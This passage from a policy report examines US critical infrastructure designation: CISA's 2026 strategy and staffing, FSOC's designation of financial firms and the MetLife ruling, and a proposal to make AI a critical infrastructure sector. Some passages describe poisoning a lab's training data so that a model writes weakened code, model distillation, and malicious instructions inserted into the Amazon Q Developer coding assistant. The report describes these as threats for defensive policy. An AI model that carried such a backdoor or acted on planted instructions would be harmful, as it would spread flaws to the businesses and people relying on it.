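NSM-22 was deliberately written to cover all hazards, but under the strategy CISA now intends to give lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches". In the introduction, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G*, Andersen promises to remove adversaries' footholds from "defense-critical infrastructure" before they can use them. This change would favor companies that matter because a hostile state might attack them during a war, and might disadvantage those that matter because a bankruptcy or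 fire would stop half the country's hospitals from working. AI appears in the strategy mostly as a technology that CISA will assess, deploy and help to secure.

CISA was to begin reviewing its services within 60 days, by late December 2026. Its plan for carrying out the strategy is due within 180 days, in late April 2027, and a progress report is due within a year, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* and MeriTalk. Until that plan appears, companies will not know whether "most consequential" refers to particular firms, particular facilities or whole functions.

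### Staff and money

CISA can mainly offer a listed company its employees' time, and it has much less of that than when the list began. CISA's key mission areas have a 40 percent vacancy rate, and the offices that would deal with listed companies may be worse off. Montgomery testified in April 2026 that DHS was halving the budget for risk management, the work of deciding which infrastructure matters most, and cutting stakeholder engagement by $58 million, or 65 percent. Press reports in 2025 put the staff reduction in the Stakeholder Engagement Division as high as 95 percent.

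The proposed $707 million cut for fiscal year 2027 would leave CISA with roughly $2 billion. The previous year's budget proposal would have cut the agency's funding by 17 percent, to about $2.3 billion, but Congress resisted, and early in 2026 appropriators were on course to give it $2.6 billion. John Katko, who wrote the 2021 House bill, used to say that CISA should be a $5 billion agency. Montgomery asked the subcommittee to reject the new cut as well.

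CISA officials maintain that they can still fulfill their mission. Montgomery replied that in 40 years in the Navy and government, no subordinate had ever asked him for half the budget and staff in order to do a better job. A shorter list may not solve the problem if the people who would serve the companies on it have left.

By April 2026, CISA had also gone 15 months without a Senate-confirmed director, and the nominee, Sean Plankey, had just withdrawn after an unrelated Coast Guard dispute stalled his nomination in the Senate. Andersen, who became acting director in February, still held the post when CISA published its strategy in October.

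In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, Congress ordered CISA to assess the staff and structure its duties required. According to Montgomery, the Biden administration tried for three years to complete the assessment and failed, so Congress has no agreed staffing figure to judge the cuts against.

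## Systemically important financial firms as a working example

Finance has had a binding company-level tier since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can designate large nonbank financial companies, such as insurers, for stricter supervision. It can also designate firms that run payment systems or settle trades, which the act calls financial market utilities. It has designated four nonbank companies and eight utilities. Only the eight utilities are still designated.

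### How FSOC designates a nonbank company

Designation under Section 113 of the act requires a vote of two-thirds of FSOC's voting members, including the Treasury Secretary. Only a company "predominantly engaged" in finance is eligible, meaning at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets must be financial. A software or cloud company would fail that test no matter how many banks relied on it. That may be why the House Democrats who worried about cloud providers in 2019 pointed to the rules for payment and settlement firms instead.

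*MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), the court ruling that ended MetLife's designation, sets out the two alternative tests for designation. FSOC can designate a company if "material financial distress" there could threaten US financial stability, or if the company's size, activities or links to other firms could pose the same threat even without distress. Congress listed ten factors for FSOC to weigh, including the company's debts, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a lender, and how closely other agencies already regulate it.

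FSOC's 2012 guidance divided the review into three stages. In the first, staff applied the same numerical measures to a broad group of companies, using information that regulators or the public already had. In the second, they studied the companies that stood out. A company did not learn that it was under review until the third stage, when it could submit evidence and request a hearing.

After designation, the Federal Reserve supervises the company and must set standards for its capital, debt, liquidity, risk management and exposure to any single borrower. The company must also plan for its own orderly failure. Section 113 provides no loans, legal protection or other service in return.

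### MetLife's designation and lawsuit

FSOC told MetLife, one of the country's largest life insurers, in July 2013 that it had reached the third stage. Over the next 14 months, FSOC's staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC designated MetLife on December 18, 2014, by nine votes to one. Roy Woodall, who held the seat that the act reserves for an insurance expert, dissented.

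FSOC argued that distress at MetLife could spread in two ways. Firms that had lent to MetLife or invested in it might lose money, and MetLife might have to sell assets quickly, pushing down the value of similar assets held by others. FSOC did not claim that distress was likely.

MetLife sued in January 2015. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that none of the other three companies sued, and that many people had expected MetLife to lose. Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected MetLife's first argument, that it was ineligible because so much of its business was abroad. But she rescinded the designation on March 30, 2016, because FSOC had twice departed from its own guidance and had refused to consider costs.

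The first departure concerned a company's vulnerability to distress. Under the 2012 guidance, three of FSOC's six categories of analysis measured that vulnerability. In MetLife's case, FSOC said that all six measured only the effects of distress. An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, but FSOC insisted that it had made no change.

The second departure concerned the size of the harm. Under the guidance, a threat existed only if the damage to financial markets would be severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". FSOC added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife without estimating what they would lose. For example, it said that holders of $30.6 billion in one type of MetLife-backed security "could sustain losses". MetLife wanted FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets that lenders could seize if MetLife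 failed to pay. FSOC refused because it thought a rush to sell the collateral could depress prices. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction" and objected that FSOC had measured neither the potential losses nor the potential fall in prices.

FSOC could have fixed the first fault by frankly explaining itself, but fixing the second would have required loss estimates or a different legal test. Collyer observed that FSOC's focus on MetLife's links to other firms fit the act's second test, which FSOC had not relied on.

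Her ruling on cost is easier to dispute. The act lets FSOC weigh any other "risk-related factors" it considers appropriate. Collyer held that cost was such a factor, relying on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about power plant pollution. She reasoned partly that billions of dollars in new expenses might weaken the company that FSOC wanted to make safer. FSOC replied that other parts of Dodd-Frank explicitly require cost-benefit analysis and this part does not. The Federal Reserve also had not yet written its standards for designated insurers, so FSOC would have had to guess their cost.

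The Financial Stability Oversight Council filed its *Notice of Appeal* (2016) on April 8, a day after Judge Collyer unsealed her opinion. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling, as Lambert (2016) reported in *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*. In June, former legislators Chris Dodd and Barney Frank, the act's namesakes, and former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling, according to Law360's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight*. After the change of administration, the two sides jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal, and it did so in January 2018 without deciding whether Collyer was right.

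### The other three companies and the 2026 guidance

In July 2013, FSOC designated AIG, an insurer, and GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm. It designated Prudential Financial, another insurer, two months later. It released GE Capital in June 2016, after the company had sold more than half its assets, then AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. The law professor Jeremy Kress called Prudential's release "unwise and illegal" in the title of a 2018 article. FSOC has not designated a nonbank since MetLife.

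Successive administrations have rewritten the guidance that governs these decisions. FSOC's latest proposal, published in March (Federal Register, 2026), largely restores the 2019 version.

| Guidance | Where FSOC starts | Must benefits justify costs? | Does FSOC assess the likelihood of distress? | What counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Individual companies | No | Yes, by Collyer's reading; FSOC disagreed | "Significant damage" to the broader economy |
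| 2019 | Risky activities across the market | Yes | Yes | "Severe damage" to the broader economy |
| 2023 | Whatever suits the risk | No | No | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy |
| 2026 proposal | Risky activities across the market | Yes | Yes | "Severe damage" to the broader economy |

Under the proposal, FSOC would first ask existing regulators to deal with a dangerous activity wherever it occurs. It would consider designating a company only if that failed, and would tell the company how to avoid designation. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) links the cost-benefit requirement to Collyer's ruling. The proposal would also have FSOC treat rules that hold back economic growth as a possible source of financial instability, which would give it a reason to loosen regulation as well as tighten it.

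American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* describes the likely effect in its headline. FSOC has a reasonable argument for the change, which is that regulating one company can push business toward its competitors, while regulating an activity covers every company that does it. But this approach requires a regulator with power over the activity, and the 2019 guidance itself gave the lack of one as an example of when designation might be needed.

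The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of FSOC's July 15 meeting says that members heard a summary of the public comments and would keep working toward a final version. The September meeting's agenda, as given in Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), does not mention the guidance. No final version seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the 2023 guidance remains in force, though the current members evidently do not intend to designate anyone under it.

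### Why clearing firms kept their status

A clearinghouse stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade. If the buyer goes bankrupt before paying, the clearinghouse pays the seller. It covers these losses mainly with cash and securities that it collects from its members in advance. Trading firms therefore don't have to investigate every trading partner, but the clearinghouse's own failure would hurt all of them at once.

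Section 804 of Dodd-Frank lets FSOC designate such a firm by the same two-thirds vote if a failure or disruption at the firm could spread serious credit or cash shortages through the financial system and threaten the system's stability. FSOC considers the value of the transactions the firm handles, what it owes and is owed, its ties to other institutions, and the effect its failure would have on important markets. Much of this information comes from the firm's ordinary business records. With MetLife, a diversified company, FSOC first had to imagine how the company might get into trouble, which it does not have to do here.

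FSOC designated the eight firms in July 2012. They include the clearing arm of the futures exchange CME, the Options Clearing Corporation, and CLS Bank, which settles currency trades. Each must follow detailed risk-management standards and notify its regulator before making changes that could materially affect its risks. The regulator must examine each firm at least once a year.

In return, a designated firm can hold an account at a Federal Reserve Bank, use the Fed's payment services and earn interest on its balance. The account is valuable because a clearinghouse holds very large amounts of its members' cash, and a commercial bank holding that cash might fail in the same crisis that caused a member to default. The Fed may also lend to a designated firm in "unusual or exigent circumstances" if the firm cannot borrow enough elsewhere.

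The eight firms also had regulators who understood their business. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises four of them, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission two, and the Federal Reserve the other two. By contrast, the three designated insurers gained the Federal Reserve as an additional supervisor, which had much less experience with insurance than their state regulators.

It is also harder for a clearinghouse to exit designation. GE Capital could sell its loans and stay in business, but a clearinghouse that gave up its transactions would be giving up its business. It is hard to tell how much each difference contributed. Designation probably added less work for the clearing firms, so they might have accepted it even without the Fed accounts.

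### Whether designation made firms safer

GE Capital offers the best evidence that designation reduces risk. When FSOC removed GE Capital's designation, the company had less than half its former assets and relied much less on short-term borrowing, which can disappear in a panic. GE announced the asset sales in 2015 and openly aimed to lose the designation. But its shareholders had disliked owning a large finance business since the 2008 crisis, so it might have sold much of GE Capital anyway. Some of the risk also moved to the buyers, which included banks such as Wells Fargo.

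Nobody can say whether the Federal Reserve's standards for designated insurers would have made those firms safer. The Fed proposed the standards in 2016 but never completed them, and by October 2018 no insurers were still designated.

None of the eight designated clearing firms has failed since 2012, but American clearinghouses also survived the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in 2008, before any were designated. In 2019, seven years after its designation, the Options Clearing Corporation agreed to pay $20 million in penalties after its regulators charged it with inadequate risk-management policies. The case suggests that examiners were doing their job, but that designation had not been enough to make the firm meet the standards that came with it.

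### Whether markets expect the government to protect them

Critics of the tier feared that a government list of companies too important to fail would look like a list of companies the government would rescue. Lenders would then charge those companies less, giving them an advantage over competitors and less reason to be careful. Congress wanted the opposite, and the act makes it one of FSOC's purposes to eliminate expectations that the government will shield investors from losses when a large firm fails.

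The nonbanks' behavior suggests that any borrowing advantage from an expected rescue was small compared with the burdens. MetLife went to court to lose the label, GE sold most of a business to lose it, and MetLife's shares rose by about 5 percent on the day of the ruling. Investors may still have expected a rescue, since shareholders would welcome the end of a costly status even if it had made borrowing slightly cheaper. Lower borrowing costs would not prove that they did, because stricter rules also make a company a safer borrower.

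The evidence on large banks is better, although Dodd-Frank covered them by size, without any vote. In 2014 GAO used 42 statistical models to compare what large and small banks paid to borrow through bonds. Larger banks paid less in every model for 2008 and 2009, at the height of the crisis and the rescues, but they paid more in more than half of the models for 2011 through 2013. GAO cautioned that the advantage might return if risk rose to crisis levels. Lenders' expectations of a rescue therefore seem to depend on how bad conditions are, which makes them hard to measure in calm years.

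The law gives designated clearing firms some government protection by letting them ask the Federal Reserve for emergency loans. The tier that has lasted is therefore also the one with the clearest public backing, and it may be hard to offer companies a benefit they value without leading lenders to expect a rescue.

### Lessons for other company-level tiers

FSOC gave MetLife about 300 pages of reasons and still lost in court, because those reasons did not follow its own published standards. The Department of Homeland Security would have faced the same risk under the 2020 Solarium draft, which also allowed owners to sue and whose test for catastrophic harm contained no figures. A test closer to the one for clearing firms, based on how much of a service passes through a company and whether anyone else could supply it, would be easier to defend. CISA's current list avoids lawsuits largely because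 it imposes no duties. If Congress attached duties to the list, CISA could not simply draw it up in secret, and would have to write out a case for each company and answer the company's objections.

Designation gave the four nonbanks duties but no services in return. One sued, another restructured, and the other two had their designations lifted under a more sympathetic administration. Companies in any new tier could try the same routes. The Solarium proposal's liability shield would have given those companies a reason to stay designated, as the Fed account does for a clearinghouse. Priority for CISA's services is a much weaker incentive, especially while the agency is short of staff.

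Designating companies takes far fewer people than supervising them. FSOC's budget for fiscal year 2027 is $9.3 million, according to Newsroom America, and it borrows staff from its member agencies, because the Federal Reserve and other regulators do the supervising. The work could be divided the same way for a new tier where a capable regulator already exists. Elsewhere Congress would have to create and fund one, preferably before the first designation. Even the Federal Reserve, with ample money and long experience supervising banks, never finished its standards for the designated insurers while they held that status.

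## The proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector

The most detailed plan for protecting frontier AI labs as infrastructure is *The Invisible Backbone*, by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026. It urges the President to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector through a national security memorandum. It also calls for officials to identify systemically important entities within the new sector.

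### The four parts of the sector

Kelly and Maksimov's proposed AI sector would include the organizations, facilities, technologies and industries whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. They divide it into four parts, which they nickname brains, brawn, building blocks and benefit delivery.

| Part | What it covers | Dangers the authors describe | Main owners |
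|---|---|---|---|
| Model development ("brains") | Model design, training, weights, and systems for testing models | Poisoned training data, stolen weights, copying a model by querying it repeatedly | Frontier AI labs |
| Computing ("brawn") | Data centers and the hardware in them | Physical attack, loss of power or network links, spying on a building's power use or noise | Data center and cloud companies |
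| Hardware ("building blocks") | Chip design, chip factories and their suppliers | Export restrictions on minerals, impure materials, sabotage | Chip companies |
| Delivery ("benefit delivery") | Platforms that run models for customers | Malicious code in widely used tools | Labs and cloud companies |

Under the "primary purpose" test, a data center that mostly hosts airline bookings and bank records would stay in its current sector, even if some of its machines run AI. Google is a harder case because it trains frontier models but earns most of its money in other ways. The definition covers facilities and technologies as well as organizations, so Google's AI systems would presumably join the sector without its advertising business.

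The proposed sector would also include power and communications equipment that companies build specifically for AI, such as a generating plant on a data center's campus. The Department of Energy is already the lead agency for power plants, so that plant could end up with two.

In June the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, recommended a narrower seventeenth sector that would cover AI data centers but not the labs. Its paper, *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), proposes that CISA lead the sector with more money and staff, and that the government set baselines for cybersecurity and physical security. Data centers fit the critical infrastructure system, which grew out of lists of facilities. The baselines would help protect model weights stored in data centers, but they would not cover a lab's offices, its employees or the way it trains its models.

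### CISA's four criteria for a sector

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security to review the existing sectors and told CISA to recommend a process for choosing new ones. CISA responded with a framework to help officials decide. As Americans for Responsible Innovation summarizes it, a new sector should meet four criteria:

1. Its parts do a shared job on which the economy, the government or society relies.
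2. Its disruption would have debilitating effects on national security, economic security, or public health or safety.
3. Existing regulations, policies and governance do not adequately manage its risks.
4. It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

The second criterion closely follows the 2001 statute. The other three concern whether creating a sector is a sensible way to address the danger, so something can be vital to the country without needing its own sector.

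AI meets the first criterion fairly easily. Chip factories, data centers, labs and delivery platforms form a single supply chain. A chip factory and a chatbot company share few security problems, but the information technology sector also includes both hardware manufacturers and software developers.

The case for the proposal is also fairly good on the fourth criterion. A lab has commercial reasons to guard its own premises, but it does not see attacks on its competitors and has no intelligence service. In distillation, for example, someone queries a model thousands of times and trains a copy on the answers. If a group spread its queries across several labs, each lab might see only a modest amount of unusual traffic. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation and told federal agencies to share information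 about them with companies. The campaigns support the argument that labs need the government's help, but the instruction to agencies also shows that the government could start helping without creating a sector.

The third criterion is harder to judge. No federal agency regulates frontier AI labs the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates reactors, but a sector is mainly a voluntary partnership and would not fill that gap by itself.

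### Evidence that the country depends on AI

The argument depends mostly on the second criterion, and much of the evidence for that criterion is adoption figures. Kelly and Maksimov cite a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI applications at least several times a week. In a 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional programmers used AI tools every day. Microsoft's chief executive has said that AI writes about 30 percent of the company's code, though Kelly and Maksimov caution that companies have a commercial reason to give high estimates.

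Some of the proposal's examples have little to do with frontier labs. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, utilities have long applied machine learning to power grid data, and security teams used automated tools to scan their logs in the 1990s. These systems could keep working if every frontier lab closed. The footnotes also mention a 2025 study in which only 5 percent of surveyed organizations had put enterprise-grade generative AI tools into production. The technology is moving fast, so that figure is dated and adoption has probably grown.

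The military evidence is more persuasive. In 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System a program of record, which puts it on a path to use throughout the command system. That year, American forces also used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in Iran. Losing such tools during a war could directly damage national security. But the Pentagon can write security terms into its own contracts, so it has less need for a civilian critical infrastructure sector.

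The proposal does not estimate what would happen if a major lab's services stopped for a day or a month, or how quickly customers could switch to another lab. Judge Collyer faulted the MetLife designation for a similar omission. A President does not need to meet a court's standard to create a sector, but officials would still need such estimates to decide which companies to focus on first.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

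Americans for Responsible Innovation presents Iran's March 2026 attack on Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates as a documented case of an adversary targeting AI infrastructure. Iranian state media described the targets as "the enemy's technological infrastructure".

Mark Montgomery's April testimony, *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2026), describes Iranian drone attacks on two data centers. Iran claimed it wanted to identify the centers' role in supporting its enemy's military and intelligence work. One strike caused no substantial disruption, but after the other, millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi lost access to transportation, food delivery and financial services. Montgomery said the strikes failed to achieve their stated aim but that Moscow and Beijing were surely watching.

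The attack is strong evidence that a hostile state will strike commercial data centers and that civilians will suffer when it does, but it is weak evidence about AI labs. The services that Montgomery listed run on ordinary cloud computing, and neither account mentions a model going offline or stolen weights. Under the proposal's "primary purpose" test, these two buildings might not belong to the AI sector.

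Making AI a critical infrastructure sector would also have done little to stop the drones, because CISA mostly offers advice and information and the buildings were in another country. Montgomery raised the strikes at a hearing on how DHS could better support two existing sectors, communications and information technology.

Most of the other physical evidence in *The Invisible Backbone* also concerns data centers. Large power transformers can take months or years to replace, and many AI data centers have only short-term backup power. Fiber cables often share a route with power lines, so one storm or saboteur can cut both. If many data centers in one region disconnected from the grid at once, the sudden drop in demand could destabilize the region's power supply. These are good reasons to protect data centers in general, including those that don't run AI.

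One example affects the labs more directly. The thousands of chips that train a model work in step, and according to the paper, losing 0.1 percent of the data packets sent between them can stall a training run. That would be expensive for the lab, but delaying an unreleased model would not interrupt anyone's medical care.

### Dependence on a few models

The best argument for including the labs is that a small number of companies make the models that other businesses build on. Kelly and Maksimov cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology's warning about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organizations rely on the same model and so may fail in the same way at the same time.

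Suppose an attacker slips doctored examples into a lab's training data so that the finished model tends to write code with a particular weakness. Because the model still answers questions normally and its code runs, thousands of companies might put the weakness into their own software before anyone noticed. Only the lab could repair the model. Competition among labs helps much less here than in an outage, because switching models does not remove flawed code a company has already installed.

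The closest real case in the report is from July 2025, when an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

The attacker changed the software that Amazon distributed to programmers, not the underlying model, so the attack closely resembles SolarWinds and belongs under "delivery". It shows how far a compromised AI product can spread. The paper gives no example of a poisoned frontier model causing widespread harm, so that danger, which most clearly sets the labs apart, remains a plausible prediction.

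### The refusal of space and the bioeconomy

CISA had already proposed evaluating two other possible sectors, space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology, such as biotechnology), under its framework. In 2023 the Solarium Commission's successor project recommended a space sector, partly because adversaries had attacked space systems and other sectors depended on them. NSM-22 added neither sector in 2024.

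According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials said at the time that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate space sector did not "make sense". They also said the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough to merit a new sector".

Kelly and Maksimov argue that AI passes where these two failed. They write that the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission already had authority over much of space, but that no agency has comparable authority over AI. They also consider AI's risks distinctive, citing poisoned training data, stolen weights, distillation and the concentration of foundation models.

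Their answer on space is weak because it mostly addresses a different objection. The officials they quote objected that space was spread across many sectors, not that it had enough regulators. Their main evidence for an AI sector is that AI is spread across government, defense, finance, energy and software, so an official who accepted the 2024 reasoning about space could apply it to AI almost unchanged.

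The comparison with the bioeconomy is more favorable. Poisoned training data is an unusual problem, and distillation lets a competitor copy a product without breaking into anything. Stealing weights is closer to ordinary industrial espionage, though one stolen file can be worth billions of dollars. Cloud computing is also concentrated, and it still has no sector of its own. The distinctive dangers mostly involve the labs' models, so this argument would support a sector for the labs better than one that also includes data centers and chip factories.

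Montgomery's testimony suggests that the problem persisted after the refusal. He told the House subcommittee in April that satellites gave him "the greatest heartburn" of anything in the communications sector, and that CISA saw only a fraction of what was happening in space through its dealings with satellite companies. Supporters of an AI sector could reasonably cite this as a warning against leaving a technology split across existing sectors.

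### What the authors ask the government to do

Much of the plan could go into a presidential memorandum. Kelly and Maksimov want the memorandum to:

- choose a lead agency for AI and have it develop security standards with other agencies and companies
- add AI to the national risk management plan
- identify systemically important AI entities, so that the government can decide where its resources and security standards should go first
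- direct the intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI and share what they can with industry
- let the lead agency coordinate financing, faster permits and the Defense Production Act, a law the government can use to direct private production for national defense

The last item would help companies build more data centers and secure their supply chains, so the plan is partly industrial policy.

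Separately, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what they are for, which sector uses them, and how much harm they could do. This classification is meant to help decide which entities belong to the AI sector. It could also help officials choose the systemically important ones, but the proposal does not specify how many there should be or how to identify them.

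Some of the promised gains are small. According to the proposal, designation would subject AI companies to the federal incident-reporting law, but that law will very probably cover the labs anyway. CyberScoop reported that designation brings free incident response and tailored threat intelligence, but a company in the information technology sector should already be able to request both. An agency with specific responsibility for AI and regular intelligence assessments of threats to the labs would be new.

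In the press release, Justice, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that AI "should not be protected solely by voluntary corporate measures". Yet the Congressional Research Service describes the sectors as voluntary partnerships. Perhaps for that reason, the proposal also calls on Congress to have CISA set up a task force, which would audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centers and work with companies on enforceable standards for the whole industry. It also calls for funding for security research through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The binding part of the plan therefore depends on Congress, which in 2022 did not enact even the milder duties proposed for a much shorter list of companies.

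The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, earlier published an argument that the framework is "simply unfit" for regulating AI because its boundaries are so loose that almost anything can count as critical infrastructure. The criticism fairly describes the existing sectors, but it is a stronger objection to regulating through a sector than to sharing threat information through one, which does not require exact boundaries.

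### Doubts about a lead agency

Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA should lead the AI sector because it already manages eight others and can coordinate across the government. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted that agencies would fight over the role, noting that the Commerce and Treasury departments had become more prominent in AI policy under the Trump administration. He had seen the same problem in the effort to create a space sector, which he called "as complicated as trying to find an owner", since every agency has to agree on which one will lead.

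Hayden accepted that the labs matter and expected frontier models to come under critical infrastructure protection eventually, through either a new sector or the existing ones.

Bob Kolasky, the former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expected the government to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data center operators. But he was concerned about copying the current model. He said the sixteen sectors were "all over the place" in how they functioned, so telling an AI sector to work like the others would give it little guidance. GAO's 2023 review of the lead agencies supports his view.

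### What officials have said

Before the August report appeared, GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* quoted Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, as saying that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", such as data centers and communications networks. He described AI itself as something "generated and derived from" what critical infrastructure provides. On that view, the government would protect the buildings where a lab's models run but would not treat the models as infrastructure.

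The distinction is hard to apply consistently, because ordinary software also depends on data centers and communications networks, yet the information technology sector includes the companies that write it. Andersen's practical reason is stronger. He wants CISA to move away from classifying whole industries and to concentrate on the "crown jewels", the specific systems whose loss would do the most harm, because the agency can manage that. The systems that store a lab's model weights could conceivably be among them even if AI does not become a sector.

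In June he had told a conference that CISA would practice "ruthless" prioritization of cyber-physical risks, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). These are risks that a hacker could cause physical damage, for example by opening a valve or shutting down a pump. Protecting data centers fits that priority much better than preventing the theft of model weights.

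His remarks in September also gave little support to adding a seventeenth sector. On September 9 he said the government could not protect every system equally (MeriTalk, *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans' Way of Life at Risk*). A week later he told reporters that he needed people who could "pivot from day to day", which Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, described as a preference for broad knowledge over specialization in one sector. An agency hiring generalists because it is short of resources is unlikely to volunteer to take on a sector that needs AI specialists.

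Andersen may not be the person who decides. Starks (2026) reported in November, in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, that Andersen was nearing his time limit as acting director with no nominee in sight, though some lawmakers and officials wanted to keep him.

Meanwhile, the administration has been working on some of what a sector would provide. In February, CyberScoop reported that Andersen had discussed plans for an AI information sharing and analysis center, like those many existing sectors have. On November 12, President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, members separately discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure companies to report vulnerabilities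 and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

A government statement quoted in early December in Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) makes a similar division. It describes the administration as bringing together developers of "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI, with cloud companies, chip companies and "our critical infrastructure providers". The first three groups closely match the sector proposed in the August report. The wording suggests that officials do not yet think of AI companies as critical infrastructure. However, a press statement is not a legal classification, and this one also lists technology among the country's vital industries.

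### The Carnegie paper on AI in critical infrastructure

On December 3 Kolasky returned to the subject in *Load-Bearing*, written with two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky 2026). *Load-Bearing* is mainly about the companies that use AI to run power grids, transportation and communications. Its preface calls for resilience measures in AI and its use in infrastructure but does not discuss whether to create a new sector.

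They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks they still struggle with. An AI failure at a bank might produce an unnecessary fraud alert, they write, but a failure in a water utility's control system could cut off the water supply. They expect the danger to grow as AI replaces workers, because fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. AI also needs electricity, water and communications, so failures in those services can disrupt AI, and AI failures can disrupt those services.

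The paper recommends that governments and businesses apply established resilience practices now, before AI is so deeply built into infrastructure that changes become too expensive. One advantage of this approach over designating the labs is that a utility that can still run its pumps by hand is better protected whether its AI supplier suffers a cyberattack, goes bankrupt or makes a mistake. But the utility cannot check whether the model it rents was trained on poisoned data, so it still depends on the lab to find and fix that problem.

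## Whether a frontier AI lab would qualify, and whether the duties would fit

Few people have proposed putting AI labs on a company-level list. Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closest, with a plan for officials to identify systemically important entities inside a new AI sector, but the plan names no company and sets no test. Bob Kolasky predicted that the government would designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was talking about critical infrastructure in general. No agency has published how the existing tests would apply to a lab, so the analysis below is this report's own reading of their wording. A government lawyer might read some passages differently.

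Suppose a lab has these features:

- A billion people use its chatbot every week.
- Thousands of businesses reach its models through an API, including a company whose software writes up doctors' notes in hospitals.
- It has defense contracts, and one version of its model runs on a classified military network.
- It rents its data centers from a cloud company, which owns the buildings and the machines.
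- It stores its model weights in those data centers, including the weights of models it has not released.

### Whether anything in the lab is critical infrastructure

All the tests apply only to critical infrastructure. The 2013 order, the 2020 Solarium staff draft and NSM-22 all define it as the 2001 statute does. The 2022 amendment covers any "critical infrastructure entity" without defining the term. An official would first have to find something in the lab whose "incapacity or destruction" would be debilitating.

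The chatbot's billion users are weaker evidence that the lab would qualify than they might seem. If the chatbot vanished, most of them would lose a convenience, and many could switch to a competitor within minutes. Doctors could go back to writing their own notes. The case would be stronger if some customers could neither switch quickly nor do the work by hand. The military might become such a customer. In January 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An organization that adopts AI with that priority may well come to depend on it before anyone has prepared a substitute.

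Whether a frontier AI lab would qualify depends on how long its most dependent customers could manage without it, and nobody seems to have published an estimate. Officials have usually interpreted the definition of critical infrastructure broadly, since the sectors include shops and office buildings. It is reasonable to assume that they would also count the lab's API service and the military version, and to apply each test on that basis.

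### The 2013 order

Section 9 of the White House's 2013 order excludes consumer information technology services, so it would exclude the chatbot despite its billion weekly users. The API might be excluded too, depending on whether a service sold to businesses is a commercial "product".

A determined Secretary of Homeland Security could instead list the servers that run the API, since the lab does not sell its servers. The lab's lawyers would object, with some reason, that this evades the order. Because the cloud company owns the servers and the order requires the Secretary to notify "owners and operators", both companies might receive a notice. The order does not divide responsibility between them.

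The military version of the model is the most likely to qualify. A model adapted to a classified network is hard to describe as an ordinary commercial product, and a catastrophic effect on national security is an explicit ground for listing. The outcome would depend on how the military uses the model. One that sorts maintenance records would not qualify, while one that commanders rely on to choose targets during a war might. If the lab were listed under the 2013 test, it would therefore probably be for its defense work.

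### The Solarium draft and the 2022 amendment

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's staff draft excludes commercial technology products and supporting services such as installation and repair, but it has no separate exclusion for consumer services. The lab could argue that its model is software and that running it for customers is a supporting service. The government would have the better argument, because the draft's examples of supporting services are all things a seller does for someone who already has the product. The draft's concern with the loss of cloud computing also supports the government's position.

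The lab might also rely on a clause that bars the Secretary from designating anything "based solely on activities protected by the First Amendment", but this objection would probably fail. Although a chatbot's answers are arguably speech, the Secretary would be acting on what happens to hospitals and banks when the answers stop, so the designation would not be based solely on speech.

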